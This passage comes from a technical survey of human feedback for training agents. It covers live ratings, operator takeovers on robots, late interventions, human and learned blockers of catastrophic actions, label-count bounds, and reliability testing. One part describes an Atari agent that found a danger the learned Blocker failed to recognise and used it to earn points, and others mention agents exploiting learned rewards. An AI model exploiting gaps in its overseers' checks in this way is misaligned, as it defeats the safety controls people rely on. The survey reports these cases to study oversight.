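People's rating standards also change during a session. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, studied recordings of 50 people who had continuously rated agents between −1 and 1 as the agents learned three games. Each person spent five minutes on a bowling game and ten minutes each on a treasure hunt and a game of hide and seek. Many gave nearly identical behaviour very different ratings at different times. An earlier method, GUIDE, trained a network to predict these ratings so that the agent could continue learning after the person left, but the network had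 to fit inconsistent ratings.

Pref-GUIDE converts the ratings into comparisons in three steps:

1. The program takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds.
2. It pairs each rated moment with every other, giving 45 pairs, and prefers the one with the higher rating. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it records a tie.
3. It fits a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

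If a person becomes stricter and lowers all her ratings by 0.5 over ten minutes, the differences between ratings given within five seconds of each other hardly change. The drawback is that the program never directly compares early behaviour with late behaviour, even though the biggest improvements are between the two.

In a second version, the reward models of all 50 people vote on each pair, and the share of votes becomes the label. The single-person version beat GUIDE in all three games when it used ratings from the 15 people who scored best on cognitive tests. When it used everyone's ratings, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt. The voting version did best overall, and in two games it beat a hand-written reward that gave credit for partial progress. But it needed ten minutes from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours in total.

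### Learning from takeovers: HIL-SERL

A rating tells the agent that something went wrong, but not what to do instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had a person take control of a physical robot when it needed help. Their system, HIL-SERL, works as follows:

1. *Success detector.* An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart, usually with over 95% accuracy. The robot earns a reward of 1 when the network detects success and 0 otherwise. If the detector makes mistakes, the operator collects more examples.
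2. *Demonstrations.* The operator performs the task 20 to 30 times.
3. *Practice with takeovers.* The robot practises while the operator watches. If it gets stuck or heads for a position it can't recover from, she takes over with a SpaceMouse, a joystick-like device that moves in three dimensions, and then hands back control.
4. *Storage.* One buffer holds the demonstrations and another holds the robot's practice. The program stores the operator's corrections in both, and the robot's own actions only in the second.
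5. *Off-policy learning.* Half of each training batch comes from each buffer. If the first holds 2,000 steps and the second 20,000, the program draws each step in the first ten times as often.

The robot learns a value function from what happened after the corrections, so it doesn't have to copy them and can discover that another action works better. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task, especially early in training, because these takeovers make the value function too optimistic about the positions where the robot got into trouble.

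HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts on each of 12 tasks. The table shows eight of these tasks, with the success rate of an imitation policy for comparison. For most tasks, that policy learned from a similar number of demonstrations and takeovers. The last two columns give the average time per attempt.

| Task | Training | Imitation success | Imitation time | HIL-SERL time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
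| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
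| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | – | – |

The abstract gives a training time of 1 to 2.5 hours, but training on the timing belt took six hours. Even with a perfect score in 100 attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

To test the value of takeovers, Luo and colleagues replaced them with 200 demonstrations. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for flipping the object. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot failed at all three tasks. Takeovers therefore seem to matter most when the robot has to keep adjusting its movements precisely.

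Researchers now also use live corrections to fine-tune large vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) points out that these methods generally train the model on the whole task at once. If a robot can already pick up a plug but can't insert it, much of the practice and the operator's attention still goes to picking it up.

### A takeover as a preference

HIL-SERL learns from the operator's actions but not from her rejection of the robot's actions. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), an earlier method, RLIF, gives the agent a negative reward whenever a takeover starts, so the agent can learn even if the correction is poor.

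Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, treat a takeover as a comparison between two actions in the same state. The preferred action is the operator's, and the rejected one is what the policy was about to do. They keep the usual reinforcement learning from a success detector and add a second loss for the policy:

loss = gate × (distance from preferred action − distance from rejected action)

Minimising it moves the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one. The gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the preference counts. A network learns it, using this target in states where the operator took over:

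gate target = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(operator's action) − Q(policy's current action))))

If the value function estimates 0.8 for the operator's action and 0.3 for the policy's, the target is 0.62. If the policy improves and the estimate for its action rises to 0.9, the target falls to 0.48. An old correction therefore has less influence once the robot has found an equally good action. In states without a takeover, training pushes the gate towards zero.

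The table shows success rates without human help on three tasks with a physical Franka arm. SILRI also uses takeovers, but it trains a separate imitation policy on them and keeps the agent close to that policy.

| Task | Imitation | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Press a bell from above | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

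HIL-SERL did far worse on the last two tasks than in the experiments by Luo and colleagues. This may be partly because researchers tune their own method more carefully than its competitors. Mo and colleagues also found that robots learned better when success was easy to recognise, and a fully inserted memory card is easier to recognise than a well-placed sandbag. They don't report the number of trials, and OHP-RL's two-point lead over SILRI with the sandbag is too small to be good evidence that it works better.

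SILRI and OHP-RL differed more in a further test, in which the operator moved the arm only to a safe area instead of towards the goal. SILRI's success rate with the sandbag fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. When the operator is only preventing an accident, treating a correction as better than what the agent was doing is safer than copying it. With preferences alone, and no reward for success, OHP-RL pressed the bell in only 34% of attempts.

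### When the person takes over late

If a supervisor grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the agent sees how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the road. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of late takeovers using a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor. Agents that imitated prompt takeovers earned an average reward of 4,165, while agents that imitated the same amount of data from late takeovers earned 3,343.

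In the driving experiments, human supervisors sometimes reacted late without being asked to, because they got distracted or waited to see whether the car would recover by itself.

The remedy is to ask the supervisor afterwards how late she was, on a scale from 1 (the agent had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it was too late to prevent a crash). The program then treats the stretch before a takeover as worse than a stretch without one, provided the supervisor was at least as tolerant of errors before the takeover as she was during the other stretch. It fits a cost function to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy learns to imitate the supervisor's actions and to avoid high predicted costs everywhere else.

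Zhu and colleagues also tested whether ordinary comparisons would help as much as takeovers. They collected at least as many comparisons as there were takeovers, 2,200 for the highway, and trained a cost function on the comparisons instead. All three methods in the table also imitated the supervisor's corrections.

| Task and measure | Imitation only | With comparisons | With takeover timing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
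| Highway: distance travelled | 510 | 513 | 928 |
| Highway: crashed or left the road | 85% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout: completed | 61% | 65% | 72% |
| Roundabout: crashed or left the road | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Junction: completed | 52% | 51% | 51% |
| Junction: crashed or left the road | 45% | 46% | 40% |

The highway result slightly overstates the value of timing, because that method also learned from extra drives without a supervisor. Without those drives, it travelled 833 units and crashed or left the road in 50% of attempts, still much better than with comparisons. The advantage was much smaller on the other two tasks, and the experiments used only a simple two-dimensional simulator.

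### Blocking harmful actions

When a mistake would be unacceptable, a person has to intervene before it happens rather than take over afterwards. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person check each action before an Atari agent carried it out. If the action would cause a "catastrophe", the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a network called the Blocker, trained on these decisions, took over from the person.

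The researchers defined one catastrophe for each game, and two of them acted as the overseers:

- In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own barriers.
- In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while oversight prevented all catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders. Agents that were penalized but not blocked kept causing occasional catastrophes. In Pong, they seemed to forget the danger once they stopped experiencing it.

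Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and earn more points. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, a danger the Blocker failed to recognise. Agents can exploit errors in learned rewards in the same way. Spending 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and then retraining the Blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20, to one death per 10,000 frames.

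Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the danger, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days of round-the-clock watching, or about 67 forty-hour weeks. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the estimate was at least a year. Safer agents therefore take more human time to supervise in this way, because the person waits longer for each useful example.

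One response is to automate more of the supervision. UniIntervene++ trains a second agent to decide when to take over, what to do and when to return control, with a person in reserve for emergencies.

### The cost compared with comparisons

The table shows how much human time some of the experiments took. The tasks are too different for the figures to rank the methods.

| Feedback | Human time | What the person has to do |
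|---|---|---|
| Approval (MacGlashan and colleagues) | Under 2 minutes per behaviour | React within about a second |
| Live ratings (Ji and Chen) | 5–10 minutes per person and game | Rate the agent continuously |
| Takeovers (Luo and colleagues) | 1–6 hours per task | Watch throughout and steer the robot |
| Blocking (Saunders and colleagues) | About 4.5 hours per game | Spot danger before it happens |
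| Comparisons (Christiano and colleagues) | 30 minutes to 5 hours per task | Recognise the better of two clips |

Ibarz and colleagues assumed a pace of 750 comparisons an hour. At that pace, a person could make 1,500 comparisons in the two hours that training for the dashboard takes. Several people could share the comparisons, whereas takeovers need a skilled operator, who spends most of her time watching.

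In return, each takeover provides much more information than a comparison, which gives at most one bit. If the cloth-folding arm makes ten decisions a second, a two-second takeover contains 20 actions.

Takeovers are less informative about behaviour that is merely acceptable. An operator is unlikely to take control because a fold is slightly slow or crooked, and when she doesn't intervene, the program can't tell whether she is satisfied, distracted or waiting to see what happens. Some movements are also too fast or complex for a person to correct. Luo and colleagues used no takeovers for the Jenga task, and Zhu and colleagues used a program to supervise the humanoid because it was too hard for people to control. People could still compare attempts in both cases.

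## How many comparisons reliable behaviour takes

Published label counts range from ten comparisons for a simulated robot arm to 5.1 million marks for DeepMind's playroom agent. Theorists have explained part of this range by working out how the number of labels must grow with the complexity of the reward and with gaps in the recorded behaviour. But their results mostly concern the average return, and an agent with a good average can still fail often.

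### A bound for the simplest kind of reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features. For a folded cloth, the features might be its flatness, the alignment of its corners and the time taken. People compare n pairs and answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, and a program fits the weights with the usual cross-entropy loss. Leaving out a small correction term, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

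error ≤ (C / γ) × √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The parts are as follows:

- The *error* is the typical (root-mean-square) mistake in the predicted difference in reward between two clips, taken over the pairs that people compared. A mistake of 0.5 would turn a coin toss into a predicted preference of 62%.
- *d* is the number of weights to estimate.
- *n* is the number of labels. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many.
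- *γ* is the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at its flattest point. If M is the largest possible difference in reward between two compared clips, 1/γ = 2 + exp(M) + exp(−M).
- *C* is a constant to which the proof assigns no value.

The table shows the n that brings the bound down to 0.5 with 95% confidence, taking C as 1.

| Largest difference, M | Chance of picking the worse clip at that difference | Labels, 10 features | Labels, 100 features |
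|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 27% | 1,300 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 12% | 4,700 | 37,000 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 170,000 | 1.3 million |
| 6 | 0.25% | 8.5 million | 68 million |

Multiplying the number of features by ten multiplies the number of labels needed by about eight, but raising M from 2 to 6 multiplies it by about 1,800. When one clip is far better, people pick it almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their answers whether it leads by 6 or by 7. In theory, longer clips make this worse, because M is a difference between sums and can grow with every step.

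These figures show how the bound scales and are not estimates for a real task. The exponential factor comes from assuming that every pair has the largest possible difference, but many real pairs are close and therefore informative. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on √(d/n) in general, but this lower bound does not contain the exponential factor.

A deep reward model falls outside the theorem because it learns its features along with their weights. Counting every weight as a feature doesn't help. The reward networks that Ghosh and colleagues used have three hidden layers of 256 units, so each has more than 131,000 weights. With 5,000 labels, √(d/n) is already about 5. Each predicted reward lies between −1 and 1 and each clip has 50 steps, so M can approach 100, and exp(100) has 44 digits. The bound still holds for a network of that size with fixed features, but it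 is too loose to be useful.

The theorem fits better when a pretrained network supplies the features and only the last layer learns from comparisons, the case Zhu and colleagues have in mind for language models. This may partly explain why Jelley and colleagues needed only about 100 comparisons for a reward model built on their agent's own network.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to general reward functions, including neural networks. They replace d with a measure of how many meaningfully different preference models the network can represent. The guarantee assumes that the network can represent the true reward exactly, and one step of their algorithm is computationally hard in general. *Sample Complexity of Preference-Based Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Networks* (2023) also uses deep networks,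 but to estimate how good a given policy is, which is easier than finding a good one.

### Labels on the wrong behaviour

A policy can be poor even when the error on the compared pairs is small. In the theorem by Zhu and colleagues, the policy's shortfall is at most the error multiplied by a coverage term. This term is large if the best policy differs from typical behaviour in ways that few of the compared pairs show.

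Suppose every pair of clips differs by 1 in flatness, but only one pair in 100 differs by 1 in smoothness. The coverage term is 1 if the best policy stands out for its flatness, but √100 = 10 if it stands out for its smoothness, so the same guarantee takes 100 times as many labels in the second case. If no pair differs in smoothness, no number of labels can provide that guarantee for a policy that stands out for its smoothness.

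Maximising the fitted reward can fail even when the coverage term is small. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four actions in which the resulting policy falls at least 0.1 short of the best one on average, however large n is. An action that appears in very few comparisons can win those by chance and get too high a reward, and further labels on other actions don't correct it. A pessimistic program addresses this by choosing the policy whose worst-case reward is highest across all the weights that fit the labels reasonably well. In a simulation with 10 to 500 labels, repeated 100 times at each size, the pessimistic policy kept improving while the ordinary one did not. The earlier experiments on reward hacking show the same weakness in deep networks, where pessimism is much harder to implement.

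Comparing whole trajectories can also hide what the user wants. Suppose every recording shows an arm that is either fast and then slow, or slow and then fast. Each speed appears in half of the recordings at every stage. But the two kinds of recording are equally good whether the user prefers speed or slowness, so no number of comparisons can reveal which she wants. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough in general. The recordings must cover the best policy's whole trajectories, which can be exponentially harder. If the recorded policy picks the right action half of the time, it produces 20 right actions in a row about once in a million attempts.

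In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) reach a more favourable result. They show that step-by-step coverage can be enough, with a number of labelled trajectories that grows as H⁴/ε². Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and ε is the acceptable shortfall in total reward. If the acceptable shortfall is a fixed percentage of the maximum total, doubling the length of the task quadruples the number of labels needed. The number of comparisons needed grows at the same rate, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

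The two results seem to conflict, possibly because their assumptions differ. Ren and Xie assume the recordings come from a policy that reacts only to the current state. If the state doesn't include the arm's earlier speed, such a policy would sometimes be fast throughout, and comparisons with those recordings would settle the question. Zhan and colleagues allow recordings in which certain early actions always occur with certain late ones.

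Ren and Xie show that learning a task in which all H stages must succeed can take about 2ᴴ trajectories if the only label is whether the whole attempt succeeded. For 20 stages, that is about a million. Almost every trajectory fails somewhere, and the label doesn't show where. A person who can recognise progress can avoid this problem by giving partial credit, provided that the progress they reward leads to the goal.

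### Exploring first and asking later

In online learning, the agent can produce the missing behaviour itself. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that learning from preferences then needs no more practice than learning from the true reward, under suitable assumptions. Their program sits between the person and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm:

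1. It keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far.
2. When the algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, the program checks what these functions predict, relative to a fixed reference trajectory. If they nearly agree, it returns the prediction without asking anyone.
3. If they disagree, people compare the trajectory with the reference many times. The program converts the share of wins into a difference in reward, so that 73% becomes 1, and discards the functions that don't fit.

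The number of comparisons required depends on how complex the reward is and how much precision is needed, not on how long the agent practises. A reward model trained on a few thousand labels can therefore guide an agent through millions of steps.

However, the third step is unrealistic. With ten features, M = 2 and a precision of 0.5, the formula gives about 19,000 repetitions of the same question, if its unstated constant is 1. A person would also probably remember her earlier answer. If people never erred, the method would fail, because any trajectory better than the reference would win every comparison, however small its advantage. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can then be impossible to identify.

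Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate exploration from labelling. The agent first learns how the environment responds to its actions. The program then repeatedly picks the two policies whose expected features differ in the way that earlier pairs covered least, and records an attempt by each. People label the pairs afterwards, all in one batch. For a reward that is linear in d known features, the number of labels grows with d²/ε² and with a power of the task's length, but not with the complexity of the environment.

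The theory assumes that exploration has already covered everything that matters to the reward, whereas the early clips in the experiments by Christiano and colleagues came from an untrained agent moving at random. This difference could explain why agents in those experiments did badly when a scripted teacher gave all the labels at the start, which appears to contradict the theory. PEBBLE's exploration phase is a rough practical version of exploring before asking for labels. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines randomised exploration with a similar choice of questions, and describes practical query selection and the workload of human judges as open problems.

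### Label counts in experiments

The table gives one main result from each study, in order of the number of labels. Times marked ≈ are how long a person would need to give that many labels at 750 an hour. A dash means the figure is unknown or doesn't apply.

| Study | Task | Labels | Who answered | Human time | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Jelley and colleagues, 2024 | Reach a chosen pad in a commercial game | About 100 | Program | ≈ 8 min | – | Consistently reached the left pad |
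| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | Program | ≈ 12 min | 5 | 91% of the score with the true reward |
| Torne and colleagues, 2026 | Four tasks with a physical arm | 239–325 pairs, several answers each | People | – | About 20 trials per task | 55–94% success |
| Nayak and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated off-road driving | 350 | People | – | – | 65% success from comparisons alone |
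| Park and colleagues, 2022 | Open a window | 400 | Program | ≈ 32 min | – | Matched the true reward |
| *Residual Reward Models*, 2025 | Open a window, starting from a rough reward | 400 | Five volunteers | ≈ 32 min | – | Learned the task |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight robot tasks; seven Atari games | 700; 5,500 | People | 30 min to 5 h | 1 | Close to the true reward on robots, mixed in Atari |
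| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | Open a drawer | 960 queries | Vision-language model | None for labels | – | 30% success |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Walking and running | 1,400 | Program | ≈ 1.9 h | 10 | Matched the true reward |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024 | Running robots, recorded data | 2,000 per dataset | Crowd workers | Over 2 h | 3 | Score of 73, against 82 with the true reward |
| Liang and colleagues, 2022 | Open a drawer | 5,000 | Program | ≈ 6.7 h | 5 | 99% success |
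| Ghosh and colleagues, 2026 | Open a drawer | 5,000 | Probably a program | ≈ 6.7 h | 5 | Matched PEBBLE with 25,000 |
| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Nine Atari games, with demonstrations | 6,800 | Mostly a program | ≈ 9 h | 1 with people | Beat imitation in most games (seven of nine, according to the abstract) |
| Tien and colleagues, 2022 | Reach a target with an arm | 52,326 | Program | ≈ 70 h | 3 | 10% success |
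| Abramson and colleagues, 2022 | Follow instructions in a playroom | 5.1 million marks | People | About 30,000 h of recordings | – | 89% success |

Results don't improve steadily down the table, because the tasks and starting points differ so much. Even figures for the same task are hard to compare. Ghosh and colleagues chose PEBBLE's label counts by trying between 1,000 and 30,000 on each task and taking the smallest number that gave a success rate above 50%. For opening a drawer, that number was 25,000. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, PEBBLE opened a drawer in 94% of attempts with only 5,000 labels. The amount of practice and other settings might explain this difference, which is as large as the savings reported for many new methods.

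### Where more labels stop helping

Within a single task, an agent's score tends to rise slowly with the first labels, then sharply, and then level off. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, PEBBLE scored 28 on the standing humanoid with 5,000 labels and 385 with 10,000, compared with 503 for the true reward, so extra labels were still raising the score sharply. On the two-legged walking task, their own method reached 71% of the true reward's score with 60 labels and 91% with 150, so the next 90 labels added much less than the first 60. For PEBBLE on the drawer task, going from 5,000 to 10,000 labels raised success from 94% to 98%.

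Average scores level off sooner than the failure rate does. Raising the success rate from 94% to 98% adds only four percentage points but removes two-thirds of the failures. A team that stops labelling when the average flattens may stop when more labels would improve reliability most.

Sometimes more labels don't help, as in Tien and colleagues' reaching task and in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations. In both cases, no clip showed the behaviour that mattered.

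### What drives the count

*Task difficulty* affects how many labels an agent needs in two ways. The reward can be complex, as in the playroom, where the agent had to follow almost any instruction. The behaviour can also be hard to learn even when the reward is simple. A running robot's reward depends mostly on its speed, and a few hundred labels are often enough. A robot arm has to reach an object, grip it and move it, and needs many more labels when trained from scratch.

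An agent's exploration determines whether there are useful clips to compare. Wu and colleagues' agents failed far more often without the exploration measures, even though a simulated judge still supplied the labels. Ten comparisons were enough for Yang and colleagues' agent, which learned from recordings and didn't have to explore.

The starting policy can reduce the number of comparisons needed more than any improvement in labelling. In Torne and colleagues' simulated task with two objects, 70 compared pairs were enough after 300 demonstrations of mixed quality, because the labels only had to separate the good demonstrations from the bad ones. Demonstrations also take human time, so a fair total would include them.

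*Label noise* increases the number of labels needed by a predictable factor if the errors are random and the program only needs an average. When people reverse a fraction e of their answers on a close pair, the gap between the two options' vote shares is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so detecting it takes about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels. This is 1.6 times as many for 10% errors, 2.8 times for 20% and 25 times for 40%. The figure for 10% roughly agrees with the Atari results of Christiano and colleagues, where 5,500 human labels often did as well as 3,300 scripted ones, a ratio of 1.7.

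This calculation is too optimistic when an agent exploits the reward model. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels made the agents much worse, even though they were fewer than 3% of the total. Collecting more labels doesn't average out errors that people share, such as valuing a hit in Pong over a point.

### Why a good average is not enough

A success rate of 80% over five training runs can mean that every policy fails one attempt in five, or that four policies always succeed and the fifth never does. The spread in one of PEBBLE's door-closing results suggests the second pattern. In that case, a user who can test the policies before using one could discard the fifth. If every policy sometimes fails, the user would need more labels or another method.

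Common ways of reporting results hide both kinds of failure. Each point on Christiano and colleagues' Atari curves averages reward over about 150,000 frames, so a single disastrous attempt hardly shows. B-Pref's interquartile mean leaves out the worst quarter of runs, which makes comparisons between methods steadier but discards the runs that matter most to someone who needs a dependable robot.

A few runs give only a rough estimate of how often training fails. If all five runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, and with ten successes out of ten it could be as high as 26%.

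### How many trials show reliability

The same calculation applies to testing a finished policy. If it fails with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A policy that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing 20 trials in a row (1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139).

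| Trials, all successful | Failure rate still possible |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If an agent completes a large number of trials, n, without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. One failure in 20 trials leaves a rate of up to 22% possible. A single failure also raises the number of trials needed to show that the rate is below 1% from 299 to about 470.

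For a physical robot, testing can take longer than labelling. If each attempt and reset takes a minute, 300 trials take five hours, enough time for a person to answer 3,750 comparisons. In a simulator, the same test needs only computing time.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the robot. If a cloth always starts in the same place, 300 trials test only one situation. In LIBERO-PeRM, moving to an unfamiliar layout cut a trained policy's success rate from 85% to 37%, a drop that more trials in the original layout could not have revealed.

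### Which studies meet this standard

No result in the table is a run of 300 trials without a failure. Torne and colleagues' best result on a physical arm was 94%, from about 20 trials. Ghosh and colleagues report success rates over five training runs, but not how many test attempts each rate is based on. GRAPE did run 300 physical trials, but they covered 30 tasks, about ten per task, and the policy failed half the trials.

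The strongest evidence of reliability comes from training with human takeovers. HIL-SERL's robots succeeded 100 times in a row on each of 12 tasks, which is still short of 300 per task. Together, the 1,200 successes limit the average failure rate across the tasks to 0.25%, but one task could be much worse than the others. The robots also learned from demonstrations and a success detector, but not from comparisons of clips.

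Some studies report success rates for different numbers of labels, from which failure rates can be calculated. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, failures fell from 94% with 780 labels to 56% with 7,140 and 40% with 52,326. Liang and colleagues report success rates with the full number of labels and with half. But these figures are averages over three or five runs, and most concern agents that still fail often. None of them shows how many labels it takes to cut failures from one in ten to one in a hundred.

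Saunders and colleagues came closer to measuring rare failures, although their overseers judged single actions. Another 20 minutes of correcting labels reduced deaths in Road Runner by a factor of 20, to one in 10,000 frames. The corrections targeted cases the Blocker had got wrong, which suggests that labels chosen to expose failures could be far more useful than the same number of ordinary comparisons.

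Extrapolating from the existing figures gives very different answers. PEBBLE's failure rate on the drawer was 6% with 5,000 labels and 2% with 10,000. If each doubling continued to remove two-thirds of the failures, 20,000 labels would bring the rate below 1%. If failures instead fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, as the error does in the bound by Zhu and colleagues, reaching 1% would take 36 times the original 5,000 labels, or 180,000. At 750 labels an hour, 20,000 would take about 27 hours and 180,000 would take 240. Two averages over five runs aren't enough to determine which curve is right, or whether failures would level off before reaching 1%.
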